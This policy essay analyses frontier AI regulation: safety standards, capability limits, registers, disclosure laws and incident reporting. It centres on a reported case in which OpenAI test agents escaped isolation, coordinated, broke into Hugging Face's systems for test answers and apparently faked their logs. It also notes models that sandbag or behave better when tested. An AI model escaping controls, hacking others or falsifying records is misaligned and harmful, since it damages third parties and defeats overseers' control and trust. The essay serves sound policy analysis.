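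Epoch AI was less sure about gains in finding flaws. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in model usage credits, so some of the increase may have come from more intensive searching. In curl, widely used software that earlier AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the main gains in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious.

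The evidence supports Anthropic's caution about exploits better than it supports the most dramatic accounts of the model. But it took two months and several new benchmarks to assemble, so Anthropic had to decide without it in April.

### Making a standard testable

A standard is testable if an outsider could show that a developer had failed to meet it. It needs a threshold stated in advance, a method other people can repeat, and a response decided before the result is known.

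Anthropic's upper threshold for biology shows how a threshold's wording can cause trouble. A model crosses it by significantly helping expert-backed teams make weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In the Mythos Preview system card, the company conceded that on a very literal reading this model and many others already gave "significant help" by making such teams more productive. It adopted a narrower reading, in which the help must be closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the policy. The narrower reading is sensible, but Anthropic explained it in the same document as the results it was used to judge.

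The method has to specify the number of attempts. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task one time in five. A developer that tries once has a 20% chance of seeing it succeed, while one that tries ten times has an 89% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Both could honestly say they tested the model. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted tests to be inexpensive, safe to run, and as independent as possible of the tester's judgement.

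In the Fable case, the missing piece was an agreed response. Nobody had settled how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer withdraws a model. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
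- How easily can other people find it?

Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class. It would still decide how to respond to less severe ones.

Few company frameworks had all three elements in late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues graded twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organize responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks gave a numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate, or set a capability level at which it would pause development.

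These grades measure what companies wrote, and a company can test more or less carefully than its framework requires. Some frameworks have also changed since the grading. Anthropic, for example, adopted a new version in February 2026. Under the old version, Anthropic assessed whether each model needed a particular level of protection. The new version keeps capability thresholds but gives more weight to an overall judgement of risk. That could produce better decisions when tests are poor, but proving that a decision was bad becomes harder.

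### How tests mislead

Most errors in capability tests make a model look weaker than it is. Testers may give it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. It may refuse a dangerous task that it could perform, so Anthropic also tests versions trained without refusals. It may also underperform deliberately, and developers now check for this. Testers sometimes use the wrong version. Epoch AI found that some comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 had used an early copy of Mythos, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

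Tests that are too easy also hide differences between models, and many of Anthropic's most objective tests had become too easy for Mythos Preview. The company relied instead on trends across models and reports from its own staff, and acknowledged that the trends were noisy and the reports subjective. As models improve, developers can therefore end up basing their most important safety judgements on the weakest evidence.

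Tests of behaviour are limited in a different way, because a model may behave better when something about the situation suggests a test. Good behaviour in testing is therefore only partial evidence of how the model will behave in use. Rare failures are also hard to catch. If a model does something destructive once in 100,000 sessions, a developer that runs 10,000 test sessions has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet ten million real sessions would produce about 100 such incidents. Continued monitoring is the only practical way to find failures this rare, and some harm may already have happened by the time they are found.

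### Protecting the weights

Anderljung and colleagues also listed frontier-model practices that they considered less developed, including state-of-the-art security. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND later described five levels of protection. The lowest stops amateurs, and the highest is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states.

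Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that a company's safety framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights. The law does not set a required level of security. The EU Code requires a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. Neither text clearly requires protection against a major intelligence agency, which may have the most to gain from stealing the weights.

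Even perfect security for the weights would not prevent distillation, which is why Fable's classifiers look for that too.

### Limits on internal use

Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which it had not done for any earlier model. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. A 24-hour check is short, given that GPT-6 Astra's typical attack on AISI's Zero Energy range took longer.

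SB 53 requires large developers to say how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It sets no waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

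A waiting period is easy to define and fairly easy to check, but it is useful only if people spend it testing. A developer also loses the most by waiting when the new model would give it the largest advantage over rivals.

### Limiting jumps in capability

A developer's safeguards, tests and experience come from earlier models, and they become less reliable the more a new model differs from those. The 2023 proposal therefore suggested that developers avoid large jumps between models. A standard could define a jump as a multiple of the training compute of the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for better methods.

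For example, suppose that model took 10^26 operations and the limit is a factor of four. If improved methods have since doubled what each operation achieves, the next model may use only 2 × 10^26 operations, which equal 4 × 10^26 with the old methods. The developer can do this calculation before training, but it depends on a disputed estimate of how much methods have improved.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos Preview did not break the trend once its greater size is taken into account. If so, a limit on compute might have flagged it before training began. A limit on measured capability would have been harder to apply. If the rule had forbidden models more than six months ahead of the trend, Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, with a range of 3 to 13, would have been too imprecise to determine whether Anthropic had broken the rule.

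Limiting the size of each step doesn't limit speed unless the rule also sets a minimum time between steps. Without that minimum, a developer could take only small steps, doubling its effective compute every month, and still finish the year with 4,096 times as much. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the SAFE AI Act draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The sponsors' announcement, from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, highlights safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties and emergency powers but does not mention the power to limit capability growth, which may be the most far-reaching part of the bill.

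One objection to limiting American developers is that developers abroad would keep going. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that the limits would slow Chinese companies too, by leaving them weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. If most Chinese progress comes from such copying, the gap between the two countries might hardly change, but if little of it does, American developers would lose their lead.

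A limit would also slow down defenders. The partners in Project Glasswing used the same jump in capability that worried Anthropic to look for flaws in their own software. A government that limited release would have to decide whether to let such defenders use a stronger model while everyone else waits, but if it limited training, there would be no stronger model to give them.

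## Registration and routine disclosure

Officials can enforce a limit on how fast models improve, or any other safety standard, only if they know who is training what. Suppose a company starts training a large model in January, gives it to its own researchers in June and sells access to it from November. Four different duties could keep outsiders informed. The company *registers* with a government, ideally before January, so that officials know who it is. It *notifies* them that this particular model exists or is in training. It *reports in confidence* on what could go wrong between June and November, while only staff use the model. It *publishes* its safety framework and, in November, a transparency report on the model. A company can fully perform one of these duties and still leave officials ignorant of everything the others cover, although people often call all four "transparency".

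| Duty | Who receives the information | When | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering | A government office, which may publish the names | Before the company operates, then at each renewal | Contact the company and notice who is missing |
| Notifying | The European Commission; until 2025, the US Commerce Department | Before or during training | Ask for documents and start supervising the model |
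| Publishing | Anyone | Framework: kept up to date; transparency report: at release | Compare companies and hold each to its own words |
| Reporting in confidence | California's Office of Emergency Services; from 2027, New York's AI office | Normally every three months | Read it and, in New York, pass it to other agencies |

### New York's register

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the statement to give the company's name, its addresses and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, so many will have nobody to list. The company must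 renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

Developers may not operate without filing a statement, but the section includes no grounds for officials to refuse a complete one, so the requirement differs from a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, though other penalties under the Act can also apply. Registered developers also share the cost of running the office.

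The office is still small. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire only in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Registration has since opened, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office will publish the names of the companies that have filed, so a journalist or a rival can point out any company missing from the list.

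The required contents do not cover particular models, although the office may ask for more. New York could therefore know who owns a developer without learning from the register what it is training. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with the new under secretary of commerce, who would keep a public registry. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan includes no duty to name owners. California has no register, so its officials have to identify developers from the documents those companies publish or submit.

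### What the pathogen register has caught and missed

Registering AI developers has a precedent in the United States, which has for decades required some laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins to register. In 1995 a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier of laboratory cultures, and the next year Congress required controls on transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that kept them without transferring them did not have to register, so when letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, investigators had no complete list of who held the strain. A 2002 law extended the requirement to laboratories that only possessed them.

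Two federal agencies run the register, which now lists more than 200 organizations. Inspectors visit them, the FBI screens staff who will have access, and the agencies must approve each transfer in advance. These extra powers make the scheme closer to a licence than New York's register is, and they provide most of the scheme's protective value. The list itself is mainly useful for identifying which organizations to inspect and as a starting point for investigations.

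Registration of dangerous pathogens has failed in two instructive ways. In 2014 a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room in Maryland. No register had listed them because nobody knew they were there. A year later the US Army discovered that its laboratory at Dugway, Utah, had been sending out live anthrax for over a decade, believing the spores were dead. Nearly 200 laboratories had received some, directly or through other laboratories. Dugway was on the register, but its method for killing the spores was unreliable and its checks had missed those that survived.

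A frontier developer is easier to find than a vial in a freezer, because training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The trained weights are harder to track because, like a bacterial culture, they can be copied without using up the original. A register of developers therefore gives little information about who holds copies. A registered developer could also repeat Dugway's mistake by sincerely believing that its safeguards work when they don't.

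### Notifying a government about a model

The EU's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission of each model that has passed the compute threshold or is going to. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run, so they may notify the Commission months before there is a finished model to test. The Commission can then request technical documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model. It must also publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk.

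The United States briefly had a similar duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect three kinds of information from companies developing, or intending to develop, models above the order's thresholds:

- their training plans and how they protected the training from theft or sabotage
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
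- the results of safety tests, including attempts to make the model misbehave

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. Critics thought that supervising AI safety went beyond the law's purpose.

The White House said in January 2024 that it had used these powers to make developers report. In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on any qualifying training they planned for the next six months. The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

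No federal duty has replaced the 2023 order's requirement that developers report on future activity. Developers have instead made voluntary testing agreements with CAISI, and later joined the voluntary schemes of June and September 2026. The state laws restored part of the lost visibility, but they mostly cover models already in use, and neither California nor New York requires a developer to report that it has begun training a model.

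China's filing system works more like approval, because a company cannot properly launch its service until officials have reviewed its application, tried out the model and accepted the filing. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to complete a safety assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Technical guidance from 2024 asked them to keep at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model gave acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Much of the testing concerns political content. The regulator publishes a list of accepted services, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025.

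The filing rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A regulator can therefore have detailed information on hundreds of chatbots but no filing on a laboratory's most capable model, if the laboratory has not offered it to the public.

### Published frameworks and transparency reports

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, requires large frontier developers to disclose more than smaller ones. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a report with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their frameworks.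 A system card counts as the report if it contains the required information.

The wording also varies between states. California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. A developer that gives only general principles would find its document easier to defend in California than in New York.

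In the EU, officials see more than the public does. Signatories of the Code of Practice send their full framework and model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where this is necessary for dealing with systemic risk. California has no fuller version for officials, who normally read the same framework and transparency report as the public, with the same redactions.

The best broad measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the researchers had introduced harder indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and what happened once people used their models.

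That edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has helped. The low score for compute matters for the other duties too, because outsiders need to know how much compute a company used to check whether it should have registered or notified anyone.

### Confidential reports on internal use

Developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards to assess the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet together and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No transparency report was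 due on the research model because OpenAI had not deployed it.

SB 53 covers such models through a separate reporting requirement. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but amendments made them confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

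Under the wording "any assessment," a developer that carries out no assessment in a given quarter arguably has nothing to summarize. But the developer's framework must describe how it assesses these risks, and the developer must follow that framework. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office may show them only to staff who need to know.

New York copied the arrangement with two changes, set out in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). The office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly, and it may share the summaries with other government bodies. California's sharing clause lists incident reports and reports from employees but not internal-use summaries, so it gives state officials no explicit authority to send those summaries to CAISI.

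Narayan proposes that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Secure transmission would not exempt the reports from public-records requests, though. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own records law, but an agency elsewhere that receives them must follow its own state's records law or the federal one.

A quarterly summary is also too slow to warn anyone of an escape that unfolds over hours or days. It is better suited to gradual changes, such as a developer giving its models access to more internal systems each quarter.

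### Tracking AI that does AI research

Legislators are particularly worried that as models gradually take over more of the work of building their successors, progress could speed up inside a company before outsiders see any new product. In the month after the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by his office, describes three measures. CAISI would track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own. Its pre-release tests would cover that skill directly. Federal evaluators working with a developer could also request its internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and how the developer calculated them.

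Those internal figures would add the most information, because tests measure what a model can do under set conditions but not how much a company relies on it. Suppose a developer reports that AI ran 40% of its experiments without human review in spring and 80% in autumn. Tests of the model might show only a modest improvement, even though people had stopped checking most of the experiments.

Such a figure is easy to distort. A company could lower it by having an employee click "approve" on each experiment without reading it, or by counting many trivial tasks that people still do. The bill's request for methods as well as estimates would help evaluators notice this. But evaluators could only "request" figures, and the sponsors describe this power as part of voluntary testing agreements, so a developer that signs no agreement might not have to answer. Linking the same questions to the FRONTIER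 Act's duty to report risks from internal use would require those developers to answer too.

### Could the files leak?

In January 2024, hackers broke into an online tool that American chemical plants used to file their security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses. The agency that ran the tool found no evidence that the hackers had taken data, but told the plants that the hackers might have seen it. The plants had created much of that information because the government required it.

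The state laws largely follow the advice of Anderljung and colleagues to collect little information and show it to few people. No state receives model weights, and the internal-use reports are summaries. A developer may redact documents it publishes under SB 53 where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

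These protections work against the purpose of the reports, since an official cannot check a summary without the full document. The developer also makes the first decision about what counts as a trade secret. Letting an official inspect the full document at the developer's office would reduce the risk of a leak without leaving that decision entirely to the developer.

### Does anybody use the reports?

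The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have argued that mandatory disclosure mostly fails because people don't read it, don't understand it or can't act on it. They were writing about documents such as loan terms and privacy policies, but few chatbot users will read the developer's safety framework either.

Frontier disclosures have a more expert readership. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law only because OpenAI had published a framework to compare with its conduct. The researchers who graded twelve company frameworks in 2025 likewise needed the texts. AEI also values mandated transparency as a way to hold developers to their safety commitments. SB 53 supports this by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

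The objection is more convincing for the confidential reports. Outsiders can't read them, so their value depends entirely on a few officials. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but that report need not include findings on internal use, even in anonymized form. The legislature could find out whether anyone uses the confidential reports by requiring the office to state each year how many it received and how often it asked a developer a follow-up question.

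### Compelled speech

The most serious legal threat to these laws is the First Amendment, which protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome often depends on which of three tests a court applies. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under the intermediate test for commercial speech, from the case *Central Hudson*, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. Under the most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, the state may require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information if the burden is reasonable.

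The test case is a challenge to AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints long extracts from the ruling. Bernal found that the law probably regulated commercial speech, since customers could use the information to choose between models. He found nothing in it aimed at influencing models' output. But he applied the intermediate test rather than the lenient one, and thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once there was more evidence.

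xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. A broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. Groups supporting California want the court to apply a more lenient test. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, also took the state's side on this point, arguing that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

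Another Ninth Circuit decision from the same month, on climate disclosure, may be a better guide to SB 53's prospects. On 9 November the court let California require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it held that requirements to disclose emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain and to report on climate-related financial risk probably violated the First Amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

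That fits a pattern Sokhansanj and Arnold had noticed in June, in which judges more readily accept requirements to disclose facts about a product than requirements to say it may be harmful. Requirements to disclose a company's name, its owners and a model's release date therefore look safe. Requiring developers to publish a framework is probably defensible too, since the court suggested in 2024 that a state could make social media companies disclose their existing moderation policies. Requiring a summary of catastrophic risks is the most open to challenge, because the developer must judge how dangerous its own product is. California can reply that developers choose their own thresholds and methods, and that business customers want to know about such risks.

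A court might still block a requirement to file risk reports even if the reports were confidential. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies assess the risks their services posed to children, even though the assessments would have gone to the state and not to the public. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts where they can. A law could require a developer to disclose which tests it ran, how many attempts it gave the model and what the model scored, and leave others to judge how dangerous the model is.

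## Incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer decides when to release a model, and therefore when its transparency report is due. An incident report is due because something has gone wrong, which the developer may prefer to keep quiet. In these laws an *incident* is an event that a developer must report, whether or not it hurt anyone. People confuse incidents with three other things, all of which played a part when AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026:

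- A *software flaw* is a weakness in a program, even if nobody has ever exploited it. The agents found several, and OpenAI reported flaws to the company that maintains the software.
- A *near miss* is an event that could have hurt someone but didn't. In May, an agent reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access, and OpenAI's account mentions no damage to outsiders on that occasion.
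- *Harm* is the damage itself, such as the loss of private data and the work of rebuilding Hugging Face's systems.

If a law requires reports only after harm, officials receive few of them, often after the press has covered the incident. Requiring reports of near misses as well gives officials earlier warning but much more to read.

### Which events count

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four kinds of event in that definition require actual harm, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also explains. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same four categories but removes the harm requirement from two of them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice follow a different list.

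| Event | Three state laws | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or gains access to model weights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without harm | Reportable without injury, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without harm | Only if it leads to a serious breach or a listed harm |
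| A catastrophic risk materializes | Reportable once harm occurs | Reportable once harm occurs | Reportable under the listed harms |
| Model deceives its developer to get round controls | Reportable without harm, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as the states | No separate heading |

Under the first row, SB 53 would not require a developer to tell California that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model unless the theft led to someone's injury or death.

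Deadlines vary too. California allows 15 days from discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. New York will allow 72 hours, as would the July FRONTIER text. The EU Code sets the deadline by type of event: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

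A separate House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This duty could apply before an incident occurs.

### The Hugging Face break-in, day by day

The agents broke in to look for the answers to the hacking test they were taking. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

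- **Late May:** Agents in OpenAI's training runs get unauthorized internet access and leave messages for one another. One internal team notices some of this.
- **4–8 July:** The agents' activity knocks out an internal software service. OpenAI's security team opens an incident and rebuilds the service. By 8 July the agents are back on the internet.
- **10–12 July:** The agents find Hugging Face credentials and spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend.
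- **16 July:** Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion earlier that week, discloses it publicly. It has told law enforcement but does not know which model was responsible.
- **19 July:** A security alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity on the company's own network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects that activity to the break-in.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its involvement.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes a full technical report.

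In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in but left out the warning signs from May and early July. OpenAI explained in August that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board. So the company had some of the relevant information about seven weeks before it understood what was happening.

### What each law would have required

Nobody was injured, so this could have qualified as a critical safety incident in California only under the deception heading. Arnold and Llerena divide that heading into three conditions, all of which an event must meet.

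This condition requires the model to use deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The San Francisco news site Mission Local later reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. That finding makes the condition easier to meet.

The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

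Finally, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. The break-in did limited damage, far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. However, OpenAI later called it a "warning shot", which gives some support to the view that it met this condition.

Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the office had decided the case did not meet the threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). OpenAI published its technical report 16 days later. Arnold and Llerena see a basic mistake in laws that require a report only after the developer has determined whether a model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown, because officials often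 need an investigation to learn either.

The escape would probably have counted as a loss of control under the July FRONTIER text, although the bill's summary does not define that term. The event fits the EU Code's heading for cybersecurity breaches well, and OpenAI had signed the Code. The main doubt is which models the Code covers. The research model behind most of the activity was never meant for release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also copied some of Hugging Face's private data.

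In every case the duty would have fallen on OpenAI. Hugging Face was the victim, so its legal duties came from ordinary data-breach law.

| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Reportable? | Recipient | Due, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No, according to the state | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August, had it qualified |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in effect | Same doubts as in California | New York's AI office | 23 July |
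| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced 23 July | Probably | Under secretary of commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | 23 July |
| EU Code | Duties in force; no fines until August | Probably, for GPT-5.6 Sol | European AI Office | 25 July |

OpenAI disclosed the incident a day after making the connection, sooner than any of these deadlines would have required. The length of the deadline therefore mattered less than the event that triggers it. If a 72-hour deadline for reporting loss of control had started when one team noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, a report would have been due about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. If it had started only when senior staff understood what had happened, no report would have been due until late July. California's deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" an incident, which leaves open whose knowledge counts.

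Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the break-in. SB 1047 did cover models acting without a user's request, and it set a 72-hour reporting deadline. But the event also had to increase the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, so lawyers could have had much the same argument.

The case for narrow definitions is that agents misbehave in tests all the time, and a small office can't study every escape. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. Arnold and Llerena reply that a short report takes little effort, so a law can require many of them and keep narrow definitions for heavier duties. Developers could also report most events periodically, with urgent deadlines for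 the few that need a quick response. Periodic reports would suit the Hugging Face case, in which the most useful information was a pattern that built up over weeks.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposal would cover conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face break-in, but might not include the escape in May, when the agents bypassed only OpenAI's own controls.

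### What a report contains and who investigates

A Californian incident report has four parts, according to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack: the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may add to the report later but doesn't have to. The July FRONTIER text requires similarly little and leaves the rest to future rules.

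A few sentences could satisfy the California rule without answering the questions that Arnold and Llerena collected after the break-in: how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions the agents had received, whether anything similar had happened before, and how long OpenAI took to warn those affected. OpenAI eventually answered several of these questions voluntarily. But Fortune (2026) reported that two days after the company's first statement, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

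The EU Code has signatories report incidents in stages. A signatory sends a first report by the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events and, in time, the incident's root cause. Early reports can therefore be short, so engineers can deal with the emergency first.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the reporting section of SB 53 gives it no power to demand documents or question staff. After the break-in, state Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation. Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for records, with little success, according to Mission Local.

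OpenAI chose its own outside investigators, including the security firm CrowdStrike. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the agents' behaviour. The terms limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. Their findings are valuable evidence about the models but provide little evidence of whether OpenAI responded responsibly to the signs from May.

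California has not published a count of incidents. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's portal had received any reports, and he did not give a number. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, which lists no earlier filing. A low count in that summary would be hard to interpret because the law may cover few companies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI.

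### Lessons from aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The United States opened a confidential system for reporting aviation near misses in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

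A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It can subpoena witnesses and records, but it cannot fine anyone, and courts may not use its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. People therefore have a reason to report small mistakes, and investigators don't depend on their cooperation after a crash. California's scheme for AI developers promises no leniency to people who report and has no dedicated investigator.

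The United States had a body like the second one for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under a presidential order to study major attacks. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion that exposed US officials' email. But it had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It also had no basis in statute, so the department could dismiss its members without a vote in Congress. The department did so in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A board for AI incidents would need a statute to prevent the same thing from happening.

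The confidentiality of aviation reporting would be harder to copy. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but readers could easily guess which of a handful of AI companies had run a test with over a thousand agents. Aviation reports also come mostly from individuals, while SB 53 reports come mainly from companies, whose lawyers will read them before they are submitted.

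### When looking for problems creates a duty to report

A developer can report only the incidents it detects. Suppose two companies each have 20 escapes a year. One monitors its agents closely, so it detects 90% of the escapes and reports 18. The other detects 10% and reports two. If officials, customers or journalists treat the number of reports as a measure of danger, the first company looks more dangerous, and its managers have a reason to spend less on monitoring.

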